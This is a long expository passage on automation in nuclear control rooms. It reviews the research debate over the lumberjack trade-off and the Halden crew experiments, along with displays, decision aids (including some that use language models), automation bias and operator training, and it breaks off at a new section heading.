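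Slow faults are supposed to give operators time to think. That time helps them form a current picture of the plant and cope with the jump in workload, since half an hour is about as long as Bainbridge's manual operators needed to get a feel for the process. It helps less when operators have lost the knowledge they need. At Three Mile Island, the original crew still did not suspect the relief valve after two hours. At Unit 1, time alone could not make up for the missing readings.

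For faults in between, Bainbridge suggested that operators could gain time with a few responses they had practised until they took little thought. If a fault required more actions than an operator could complete in time, automation would perform the remaining ones.

Simulators can supply much of the missing practice. A simple one can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need frequent sessions on a realistic simulator to learn to react quickly and accurately. Simulator practice addresses the loss of manual skill fairly directly, along with much of the loss of knowledge, but it cannot show operators what their own plant is doing on the day of the fault. Instructors also cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving as well as set responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticize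 an old management principle that workers should learn only what their specified task requires. An operator trained that way would have no reason to learn how a condenser behaves in a total blackout if the specification omitted blackouts.

Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Operators at one automated plant seem to have liked manual control, since they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there.

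Operators make mistakes under manual control too. In the feedwater trips at Westinghouse plants, even well-practised operators lost control of a difficult process. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a process gets into trouble ten times a year under manual control and a practised operator fails to recover it one time in 20. That is one serious failure every two years on average. If automation cuts the trouble to once a year, even an operator who fails in four takeovers out of ten will have fewer serious failures, about one every two and a half years.

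This calculation is a strong argument against bringing back manual control, but Bainbridge did not propose that. The argument about takeover still holds, because the operator in the example has become eight times as likely to fail when he has to take over. The calculation also counts every failure as equally bad. If the nine upsets that automation prevents would each have lost the plant a day's production, and the one that remains could damage the core, the plant may have become more dangerous even though it has fewer failures.

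## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

The eightfold increase in that example was invented, and researchers disagree about whether any such increase happens in a real control room.

Many of them expect one. Their hypothesis is the routine-failure trade-off, also called the lumberjack effect. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, puts it as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". The height of the tree is the degree of automation. As it rises, the hypothesis predicts that:

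- routine performance improves;
- the operator's workload falls while the automation is working;
- the operator's situation awareness declines;
- performance after the automation fails gets worse.

This goes further than Bainbridge, who mostly contrasted supervision with manual control. If the trade-off holds at every step, a crew should cope worse with a faulty change of feedwater valves under management by exception than under management by consent, even though it supervises in both cases.

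### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested these predictions by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Few had reported the size of their effects, so the team used rankings. For each experiment they ranked the designs from least to most automated, then again by results, counting two designs as tied if their results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement).

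For example, suppose an experiment compares three designs, and people do reliably better with the most automated one than with either of the others. Of the three possible pairs of designs, two agree with the prediction and one is tied on performance:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

= 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

The averages across experiments were:

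| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Experiments that fit the prediction | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | 5 | −0.34 |

All four averages differ in the predicted direction, but only the first result is secure. The published p-value for workload is 0.056, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.11. The decline in awareness is at the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for failures looks firmer, at 0.03, but the team used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06.

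Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. A design that slowed every operator by half a second could produce the same tau as one that slowed them by five minutes, and a large loss in a small experiment could produce a tau of zero.

The trade-off looked strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For feedwater, a display that works out that the steam generator is losing water is on one side of that line, and a system that decides to open the valve is on the other. Among the six experiments that compared the two kinds of design, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. The team therefore recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeover is a serious concern. But only two of the six experiments contributed to the −0.90, and both came from a Berlin group that included two members of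 the team.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four. With more automation, airline pilots did better at routine work, Air Force personnel did worse at a task that was new to them, and the other two groups showed no reliable difference. Three of the four measured awareness, and none of those found a reliable decline. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the pooled result might hold for simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but that nobody had shown it for complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later agreed, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the lack of real operators was an "obvious drawback".

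Mica Endsley reads the same experiments differently. One had six participants and another had three in each condition, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. In both, people still tended to do worse with more automation when conditions were difficult. Twenty air traffic controllers also tended to do worse with an unreliable automated aid than when working by hand. The ranking method scores tendencies like these as zero.

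### What happened with crews at Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning had data more relevant to plants, because the Halden laboratory had been running automation experiments since the 1990s. In a 2009 experiment, the automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50 percent power and did basic monitoring along the way. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, and they had to support the automation when systems failed. If high automation puts people out of the loop, it should have done so in this experiment.

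The researchers checked awareness and performance scores, simulator logs, video and interviews for signs that a crew had lost touch with the plant. A process expert also pressed a button when a crew seemed to lose touch and again when it recovered. The first sorting classed 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of it. Experts then examined the 17 in detail, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

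The researchers searched for outliers, so they could detect one crew that was lost for ten minutes but not a modest slowing that affected every crew. They varied the displays, staffing and difficulty but not the degree of automation, so they could not compare the start-up with a less automated one.

Two experiments from 2002 varied the degree of automation by changing how much of a procedure the computer handled. The first used EDF's FITNESS simulator. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), but automation had no reliable effect on how well they handled failures, their awareness or their workload. If each person worked at every degree of automation, the degrees of freedom imply three degrees of automation and only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another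 as licensed operators. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The second experiment became the centre of the dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews of three worked in Halden's full-scope simulator, each at four degrees of automation, from manual upward.

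Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario in more detail. The crew spent about 30 minutes on a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to the next step. As at Three Mile Island, the remedy was to close a block valve. The researchers then caused a disturbance, such as a leak or a pump trip, that made the plant rely on the relief system. After that, they caused an automatic reactor trip, which used the same valves again. Each time, the crew should have closed the block valve quickly to stop the loss of coolant.

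| Outcome | As automation increased | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No reliable change | p = 0.78 |
| Task performance | No reliable change | p = 0.70 |
| Workload | No reliable change | |
| Situation awareness | Better | F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Cooperation with the automation, as rated by operators | Worse | F(3, 63) = 14.69, p ≤ 0.01 |
| Out-of-the-loop difficulty, as rated by operators | More | F(3, 63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |

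(The first two p values come from a later analysis that added two more scenarios.)

Skraaning and Jamieson say that automation accounted for 30 percent of the variation in awareness, but that figure applies to the straight-line trend across the four designs. For the overall difference between the designs, the share is 3 × 2.68 ÷ (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 11 percent. By the same calculation, automation accounted for 41 percent of the variation in ratings of cooperation and 20 percent for out-of-the-loop difficulty, so its effect on the operators' complaints was larger than its benefit to their awareness.

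Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Five objections and the answers to them

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Endsley and the psychologist Shayne Loft took up the argument again in 2024.

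Wickens and colleagues' most basic objection was that a valve had failed, not the automation. The procedure system never gave wrong advice or missed a critical reading. An aid that keeps working may well help a crew handle a fault elsewhere, so the finding that more automation did no harm is unsurprising. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this view of failure too narrow, because the broken valve left the automation unable to continue. Endsley, otherwise a critic, agrees with them on this point because many real failures are of this kind. But the experiment tested only what crews do when automation visibly stops, not whether they notice when it keeps running but is wrong, which is probably where a passive supervisor is most at risk.

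The awareness measure is open to a stronger objection. After each scenario, operators rated how important plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether those ratings agreed with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had missed earlier.

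Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall one isolated event. They also say that no awareness measure is sufficiently validated for process control. Their questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking method whose scores had correlated moderately (about 0.5) with scores on a standard test that pauses the simulator to ask questions. That correlation supports the eye-tracking method but does not validate the questionnaire that replaced it. The questionnaire measured part of situation awareness at best. Its result is not good evidence that automation improves awareness, but it does not support the predicted decline either.

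Wickens and colleagues also thought that the operators' ratings deserved more weight, since the questions about out-of-the-loop difficulty addressed the dispute most directly. Loft agrees, arguing that experts often know when a task is near the limit of what they can manage. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the model does not predict how operators feel, and that the ratings could reflect unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation or the researchers' own influence. These doubts are reasonable, but the same operators also filled in the questionnaire that produced the awareness scores, so it is hard to rely heavily on the scores and set the ratings aside.

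Eight crews may also have been too few. In a simple comparison of two designs, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original analysis may have been weak on this point. They added data from two more scenarios, which they say raised the statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect) to 0.94, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. This is their best answer to any of the five objections, but the power depends on the effect size assumed, and the experiment could easily miss a smaller effect.

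Finally, the researchers did not measure routine performance in this experiment, so they could not test whether better performance in normal running comes with worse performance after a failure. They could still test the prediction about failures by itself, and that prediction matters most in a plant.

Endsley also cites accidents as evidence, classing 58 percent of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review as involving people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. These cases show that experienced crews can lose track of what automation is doing. But the list leaves out every flight on which a crew took over successfully, so it does not show that the risk rises with the degree of automation.

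### Evidence of no effect, and the first failure

A result of "no reliable effect" can mean that automation made no difference or that the experiment could not detect one. Loft proposed using Bayesian statistics to tell these two possibilities apart. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, in this case that automation slows crews and that it does not.

Suppose the trade-off predicts a slowdown of 10 seconds, and two studies both find an average slowdown of exactly zero. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that average, is 5 seconds in one study and 20 in the other. Neither result is statistically significant. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

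e^(½ × (10 ÷ 5)²) ≈ 7.4 for the precise study, and

e^(½ × (10 ÷ 20)²) ≈ 1.1 for the imprecise one.

Loft treats a factor above 5 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. The precise study therefore counts against the predicted slowdown, while the imprecise one provides almost no evidence either way.

Skraaning and Jamieson worry that the answer depends on what researchers assume beforehand. In this example, if the trade-off hypothesis had predicted a slowdown of 2 seconds instead of 10, the precise study's factor would also fall to about 1.1. Researchers would have to agree in advance on the size of the predicted slowdown, but so far the hypothesis predicts only a direction.

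Loft also proposes that surprise matters. People often miss the first failure of an automated system, then do better at catching later ones because they have started to expect them. Most experiments, including the one at Halden, present several failures in a session. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that their crews did not simply learn what to do. Some never found the block valve, and others found it late or had to work it out again in the next scenario.

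Even so, the design let the researchers observe very few first failures. Eight crews each worked at four degrees of automation, which made 32 runs, but only eight of those were a crew's first encounter with the stuck valve, an average of two at each degree. A study of first failures needs new crews for every condition. Testing 20 crews at each of four degrees would take 80 crews, or 240 licensed operators if each crew had three. Few laboratories could recruit that many, which helps explain why most of the evidence on first failures still comes from studies of students.

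### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) to propose a classification of automation failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. They thought experimenters relied too heavily on one kind of failure, in which an automatic function suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. Their three main categories are below, with examples from a plant.

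| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A part of the automation itself breaks down | The water-level controller loses power and stops moving the feedwater valve |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs, but it has bad information, hides a fault or meets conditions its designers did not plan for | A level controller keeps adding water to a leaking tank, so the level looks normal |
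| Interaction breakdown | The design leaves operators unable to tell what the automation is doing or what it can do | A controller switches to a different mode and shows this only on a page that nobody has open |

A fourth group, which they place outside automation failure, covers human and organizational problems such as inadequate training or switching something off by accident.

The categories matter for the trade-off because they put different demands on the operator. When a controller loses power, the operator has to take over its task. When a controller masks a leak, the operator first has to realize that something is wrong, even though the controller seems to be working. A crew that handles the first kind of failure well might handle the second badly.

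Experimenters have studied some of these failures far more than others. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of driving research that sorted 93 failure events into their categories. Most involved unexpected or hidden modes of operation, and only two studies used systemic failures. Emilie Roth contributed cases from Fukushima, where interactions in the automatic equipment and its logic led to different outcomes at similar plants.

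Endsley objects that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. If they do not, the classification does not help predict performance. She also thinks the classification confuses causes with effects. For example, an operator may switch off a system by accident because the button is badly placed, so the slip results from a design problem.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, raises the related worry that the label given to an accident affects where investigators place blame. If they call it an "automation failure", they look to the technology, and if they call it a "human performance challenge", they look to the operator. In either case, they may not ask why the organization never tested for the situation. Chiou would let one event carry several labels, and thinks that even an imperfect list of labels could help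 people who test new systems decide what to look for.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues instead that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how displays convey what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that it makes sense to learn how automation tends to fail before deciding what to show. Van Paassen and colleagues propose a classification with four categories rather than three.

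Skraaning and Jamieson revised their list in response and reworded some entries to avoid blaming operators. They intend the list to help researchers build more realistic failures into experiments, and do not claim that it predicts performance. Such experiments could settle Endsley's objection.

### Newer experiments

The Halden laboratory has started experiments on systemic automation failure. IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory, listed the first in the programme for a September 2023 meeting (IFE, 2023) and a second for May 2025 (IFE, 2024). Slides published by SINTEF (2024) describe operators working individually in a compact laboratory with a simulator of one small modular reactor. In one example scenario, automatic systems work against each other and hide faults in the plant. Testing people one at a time makes it easier to collect enough data, but there is no colleague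 present who might notice the fault.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, varied the degree of automation in a simulated steam generator task. They defined each degree by which steps in a version of Rasmussen's decision ladder the machine performed. Two of the more automated designs had the best combined effectiveness, one in which the machine acted with the operator's consent and one with high automation. This supports using a good deal of automation for that task. It is less useful for judging how well operators take over, because a combined score can favour a design that does very well in ordinary running and poorly after a failure.

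*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, by Qing, Liu and colleagues, reports a loss of awareness with more automated procedures. This fits the trade-off but runs opposite to the Halden result. The NRC's student experiments on consent and exception do little to settle the question.

### What the dispute leaves standing

The prediction about routine work has the best support, and few people dispute it. The prediction about failures has modest support from laboratory tasks and none from the Halden crews. However, there were too few of those crews, and they faced too narrow a kind of failure, to show that nuclear operators are immune to the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning have good reason to tell designers not to assume that laboratory results carry over to a plant, and NRC specialists Jing Xing and Niav Hughes Green share that concern. But results from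 eight crews can't establish the stronger claim that the model has little to offer.

None of these experiments tested Bainbridge's argument that operators gradually lose skills they don't use. The participants used the automation for a few hours at most, and the licensed operators at Halden presumably arrived with skills they had kept up in their ordinary jobs. An operator who has supervised a highly automated plant for ten years may be in a very different position. To find out, researchers would have to follow crews for years and periodically test them on failures they did not expect.

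For now, a plant's owner would learn more from testing a particular design than from looking up its degree of automation. For example, an owner choosing between consent and exception for the change of feedwater valves could feed the automation a false flow reading so that it tries to change valves too early. Some crews would face the fault under consent and others under exception, all without warning, and the owner could compare how many stopped the change in time.

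## Displays, decision aids and training for supervising operators

If some crews in that test let the automation change valves too early, the owner could improve the display to show when the flow reading disagrees with the valve's position, or add a decision aid to work out when the flow meter has probably failed. The owner could also train crews to question the automation sooner and to control the feedwater better themselves.

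### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Automation transparency is how far a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that "transparency" also has an opposite meaning. In computer networking and remote control, a transparent system works so smoothly that people hardly notice it. Their example is the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Emails between its developers and the regulator show that the developers designed it to run unnoticed.

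Plants also contain automation that can act unnoticed. Jamieson and Skraaning describe five kinds of automatic device in one of Halden's simulators. The right-hand column gives examples of what a transparent display could add.

| Device | What it does | What a display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action that would be unsafe at the time | Why a pump will not start, and what has to change first |
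| Controller | Regulates a level, pressure or other quantity | How far the valve is open, and how much capacity is left |
| Limitation | Keeps a quantity within its operating limits | That it is holding back a power increase |
| Protection | Keeps a quantity within its safety limits | Which reading set it off |
| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a set order | Which step it has reached, and which comes next |

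Without such a display, an operator who presses a start button and sees nothing happen may think the pump is broken when an interlock is correctly preventing it from starting. A display of valve position would also help with the leaking tank described earlier.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what five kinds of device were doing, and the crews benefited. In the third, where the automation carried out procedures and separate displays showed its activity as if it were another crew member, the benefits did not appear.

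The third experiment changed both the automation and the way the displays presented it, so either could explain the result. An interlock usually acts for one reason, which a display can show next to the pump's symbol. Automation that works through a procedure takes many steps for many reasons, and following it on a separate screen is a task in itself. Designers can't assume that transparency will help with this kind of automation, though the result doesn't prove that it is useless.

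Research outside nuclear power also gives mixed support for making automation more transparent. The best-known design model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for military systems, has three levels. The first level shows the automation's goals, the second its reasoning and the third its predicted outcome. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests and found that more transparency improved performance in some but not others. One experiment found small gains in situation awareness and another found none. The results are hard to compare because researchers put different information on displays that were supposed to be at the same level.

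### A turbine upgrade tested with one crew

In *A Comparison Study of Operator Preference and Performance* (2019), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory compared a plant's existing analog turbine controls with a digital replacement on two screens, and with the same replacement plus a third screen showing an overview of the turbine. One crew of three licensed operators used all three versions in a full-scope simulator.

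| Version | Time to start the turbine |
|---|---|
| Analog | 42 min 49 s |
| Digital | 38 min 24 s |
| Digital with overview | 34 min 44 s |

The crew always used the versions in this order, and each start-up was about four minutes faster than the one before. Either better controls or practice could explain the improvement. The researchers doubted that practice explained much, because the crew already knew the start-up well and had no training on the new screens. Their argument is reasonable, but testing it would require more crews using the versions in different orders.

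The crew also reduced the plant's output by 30 percent, from about 1,400 megawatts. With the digital controls, output typically strayed about 17 megawatts from a smooth decline, compared with 33 with the analog ones. Two coolant temperatures were slightly less steady with the digital controls. A simulator fault prevented the same test with the overview screen.

Eye-tracking showed that the turbine operator looked more widely around the panels when the overview was available. The researchers thought the overview was prompting the operator to check other instruments, which would help counter the keyhole effect. But some of the extra looking may have been double-checking, because one indicator on the overview was unreliable and the plant's procedures required operators to confirm some digital values on analog instruments.

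The researchers found no significant difference in mental workload or situation awareness, but with three people they could have detected only a very large one. The operators preferred the analog controls they had used for years, though they made several favorable comments about the new ones. An owner might reject a good design because of first impressions, or expect too much from it because of the start-up times.

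### How a decision aid gets from readings to advice

A good display still leaves the diagnosis to the operator. A decision aid does some of that work. One example is Idaho's computerized operator support system, which monitors the plant, diagnoses faults and recommends responses but leaves every control action to the crew. A diagnostic aid typically works like this:

1. It collects plant readings and checks whether they are plausible.
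2. It compares them with what a healthy plant would show, so it can spot a deviation before an alarm sounds.
3. It estimates how likely each possible cause is.
4. It compares the available responses, given those probabilities.
5. It shows the operator the best response, ideally with the evidence for it.
6. It repeats the process as new readings arrive.

A procedure aid starts from the written instructions. It keeps track of the current step, looks up the readings the step refers to, does any calculations, and offers only the steps that apply.

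Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe the mathematics of one aid for a chemical plant. It gives each response a value under each possible cause, multiplies that value by the probability of the cause, and adds up the results:

expected value of a response = Σ (value if the cause is *h* × probability of *h*, given the readings)

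Suppose the water level in a steam generator reads low, and an aid considers two causes. Past faults suggest a 70 percent chance that the level sensor is reading too low and a 30 percent chance that a feedwater pump is failing. The aid then finds that less feedwater is going in than steam is coming out. A failing pump would produce this pattern 90 percent of the time. A bad sensor would do so only 10 percent of the time, because the controller would normally respond to the false reading by adding water. The probability of a failing pump is now

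(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79 percent.

| Response | Value if the pump is failing | Value if the sensor is wrong | Expected value before the flow check | Expected value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the standby pump | 100 | 20 | 44 | 84 |
| Switch to another level sensor | 10 | 100 | 73 | 29 |

The flow reading reverses the advice, so a faulty flow meter could reverse it wrongly. The advice would then seem right to an operator who checked it against the same meter. The aid also gives no probability to causes that are missing from its list. If a feedwater pipe had broken downstream of the flow meter, the aid could only choose between the pump and the sensor.

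### AI aids in simulators

The formaldehyde experiment described earlier tested an AI adviser that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure. Amazu and colleagues compared people who had the adviser with people who had only ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. In the two simpler scenarios, the adviser group recovered faster and had fewer alarms. In the alarm flood, where people needed the most help, the adviser group acknowledged more alarms but did not make reliably fewer errors.

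Abbas and colleagues tested 47 participants on the same simulated plant and reported lower workload and better situation awareness with AI support. They also cite a nuclear study in which 32 graduate students used an aid to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The students made 25 percent fewer errors and took 25 percent less time.

Other researchers have tried to automate screen handling. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) mapped a control room's display pages and the buttons on them. Their software matches each procedure step to a path through this map, then clicks the buttons itself. It also flags steps that require several clicks, like the valve adjustment that took five actions in Pang and Dai's study. The human data came from six graduate students working on a simulator of a Chinese plant with two gas-cooled reactors. Software can click faster than a student,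 but this does not help if the step is wrong for the situation.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a language model. A neural network identifies the event from 33 plant measurements. The system then finds the relevant procedure and screen actions, while a simulated operator predicts how long a person would need and where that person might get confused. The language model helps estimate the chance of human error. If the risk is above a threshold, the system can only make a suggestion, which a person must approve.

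The researchers say that automatic diagnosis eliminates human errors in diagnosing faults. It may, but the neural network can make errors of its own. They also report that in a simulator the system anticipated problems caused by the interface and held back unsafe recommendations. This is a useful test of the software, but a plant owner would also need to know whether licensed crews handled faults better with it.

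### What plants use now

The language-model tools now spreading through American nuclear plants are used for a more modest task, finding documents. The utility PG&E installed one at Diablo Canyon in California under a deal with the startup Atomic Canyon, announced in November 2024. In August 2026 the company launched a version for the wider industry, called NIVA.

According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA has one assistant that uses regulations and technical guidance to answer questions, and another that searches reports of past events at nuclear plants. Staff, including some at Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, tried it for six months before the launch. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry organizations helped develop and validate it.

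A good tool for searching past events might help a training department find a case like the stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse before its own crews face the same fault, but it would be much less useful to an operator who has two minutes to act.

Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. Troubleshooting is closer to diagnosis, so mistakes could matter more. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported that some lawmakers and AI experts already wanted more guardrails in case use of the Diablo Canyon tool expanded.

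| System | Task | Who or what it was tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant adviser | Diagnose faults and shorten procedures | Mostly chemical engineering students |
| AutoGraph | Find and click the controls for a procedure step | Six graduate students and a reactor simulator |
| NuHF-Claw | Diagnose events and suggest steps | A reactor simulator |
| NIVA | Search documents and past events | Nuclear plant staff |

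### Predicting an operator's mistakes

An aid could also monitor the operator and offer more help when a mistake looks likely. Amazu and colleagues tried to predict failures from records that a control system already keeps, so that operators would not have to wear sensors. The records included the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, how many display pages they opened and how quickly they responded.

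Using data from 87 participants, their best model classified 89.5 percent of outcomes correctly and identified 78 percent of the failures. Always predicting success would have been right about 72 percent of the time.

These figures make the model look more useful for giving a warning than it is. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but the researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario. In the hardest scenario, they also defined failure as reaching a particular high-temperature alarm, so the count included the event they were trying to predict. The model's inputs also included which scenario each person faced, which software in a plant would have to infer. A better test would use only the first few minutes of data.

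The models also differed on which kind of support worked best in the alarm flood. One estimated a 31 percent chance of success with the AI adviser and 52 percent with ranked alarms and paper procedures. The other estimated 45 percent with the adviser and 38 percent with the alarms and procedures.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Even an accurate aid can do little good if operators trust it at the wrong times. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak and strong forms of overreliance. In weak automation bias, people follow the advice without looking at available evidence against it, as when an operator starts the standby pump without checking flow meters that show normal flow. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the advice anyway, as when an operator sees that flow is normal but still starts the pump. Displaying the flow reading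 next to the advice could help the first operator but probably not the second, who has already seen it.

People can also rely on an aid too little. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people who can overrule an AI system often do worse than the system would alone, because they have trouble telling when it is wrong.

Suppose an aid gives the right diagnosis in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who always accepts its advice gets 90 right. Another operator corrects five of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules it in nine of the other 90 cases, and so gets only 86 right. The second operator would score lower on a test that counts correct answers, but may still be safer if the five corrected mistakes would have damaged the reactor and the nine wrong decisions only caused delays.

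Explaining how an aid works can help people use it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people use an imperfect aid to avoid collisions in a simple ship simulation. Those who learned beforehand which information the aid used followed its advice more often and performed better. Following advice more often helps only if the advice is usually right, so people also need to learn when to doubt it.

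Experiencing failures seems to teach some of that doubt. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

### Practising for a takeover

Simulator training is the main remedy for lost skill and knowledge. Under licensing rules that the NRC issued in 1987, American reactor operators repeat a training programme that lasts up to two years. They take a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The rules list situations to practise, but a plant can instead use an approved programme based on its own analysis of the job.

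| How often | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Every year | Controlling feedwater or steam generators by hand during start-up and shutdown; loss of coolant; loss of electrical power |
| Every two years | Failure of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction; turbine trip; failed nuclear instruments |

Operators also have to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their licences active. These shifts keep them familiar with the plant, but the rule doesn't require any manual work, so an operator could complete them all at full power without adjusting a feedwater valve.

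How often operators need to practise is less certain. The skill losses that Winfred Arthur and colleagues measured suggest that two years is a long time to go without practising a difficult diagnosis. But American crews commonly spend about one week in every five or six in training, so they practise taking over in some form much more often than they practise any one fault. The airline pilots Stephen Casner studied had lost more of their mental skills than their manual ones. If the same is true of plant operators, extra simulator time would do more good spent on working out what the automation has done than on moving valves.

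A weakness of simulator sessions is that everyone expects something to go wrong. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had trained for. The pilots responded well when the emergencies arose in the usual way, but more slowly and less consistently when the emergencies were unexpected. Instructors can make practice more realistic by varying the timing, adding false readings and running some sessions in which nothing fails.

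Operators could get further practice by running the real plant by hand for part of a shift, as Bainbridge suggested. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often in normal operations. This is riskier in a reactor. If an hour of manual feedwater control had a one in 5,000 chance of causing a reactor trip, an hour on each of two daily shifts would cause a trip about once every seven years. Practice on a simulator avoids this risk. The best time to practice on the real plant is probably during planned power changes, when the crew is ready and the work is closer to what a takeover would require.

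### When one remedy weakens another

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an automatic collision-avoidance system. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness, but they took longer to understand the situation when the display included the system's reasoning.

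The extra time an explanation takes matters most under management by exception. In the earlier example, three proposals took 20 seconds each to check and the limit was 30 seconds. An explanation that added ten seconds to each check would leave time for only one. The explanation would help more under management by consent, where the automation waits for the operator's approval.

Recommendations can also change how people use a display. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that people studied additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it. Including a recommendation may therefore lead to better decisions but less attention to the evidence, which is a problem if the recommendation is wrong.

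The conflict between aids and practice takes longer to appear. An aid that diagnoses every small fault saves time each week, but it also removes chances for operators to practise diagnosis under real conditions. AutoGraph could similarly leave operators slow to find a control when the software fails. One compromise is to have operators record their own diagnosis of a minor fault before the aid shows its answer. They would keep some practice, and the plant would build up a record of how often the operators and the aid were right. In an emergency, the aid should give its advice immediately.

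Automation can also make training requirements harder to meet on the job. Since McGuire and Catawba automated low-power feedwater control, operators there have had fewer chances to practise one of the tasks on the NRC's yearly list, so they depend more on the simulator to learn it.

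## Running several reactors, or running them from a distance

Most nuclear crews look after one reactor from a control room on the same site. Developers of smaller reactors want crews to run several at once, or to run them from a distance. A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, compared with 700 to 1,400 from a typical large reactor, and a factory can build most of it in sections for assembly on site. A microreactor typically produces up to about 20 megawatts.

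Operating and maintenance staff are among a plant's largest running costs, and a small reactor sells less electricity to pay for them. Developers therefore propose having one crew run several reactors, moving the crew to a distant control centre, or building reactors that stay safe even if the crew does nothing. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 68 small modular reactor designs in development but only two commercial plants in operation, one in China and one on a Russian barge.

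### One crew for six reactors

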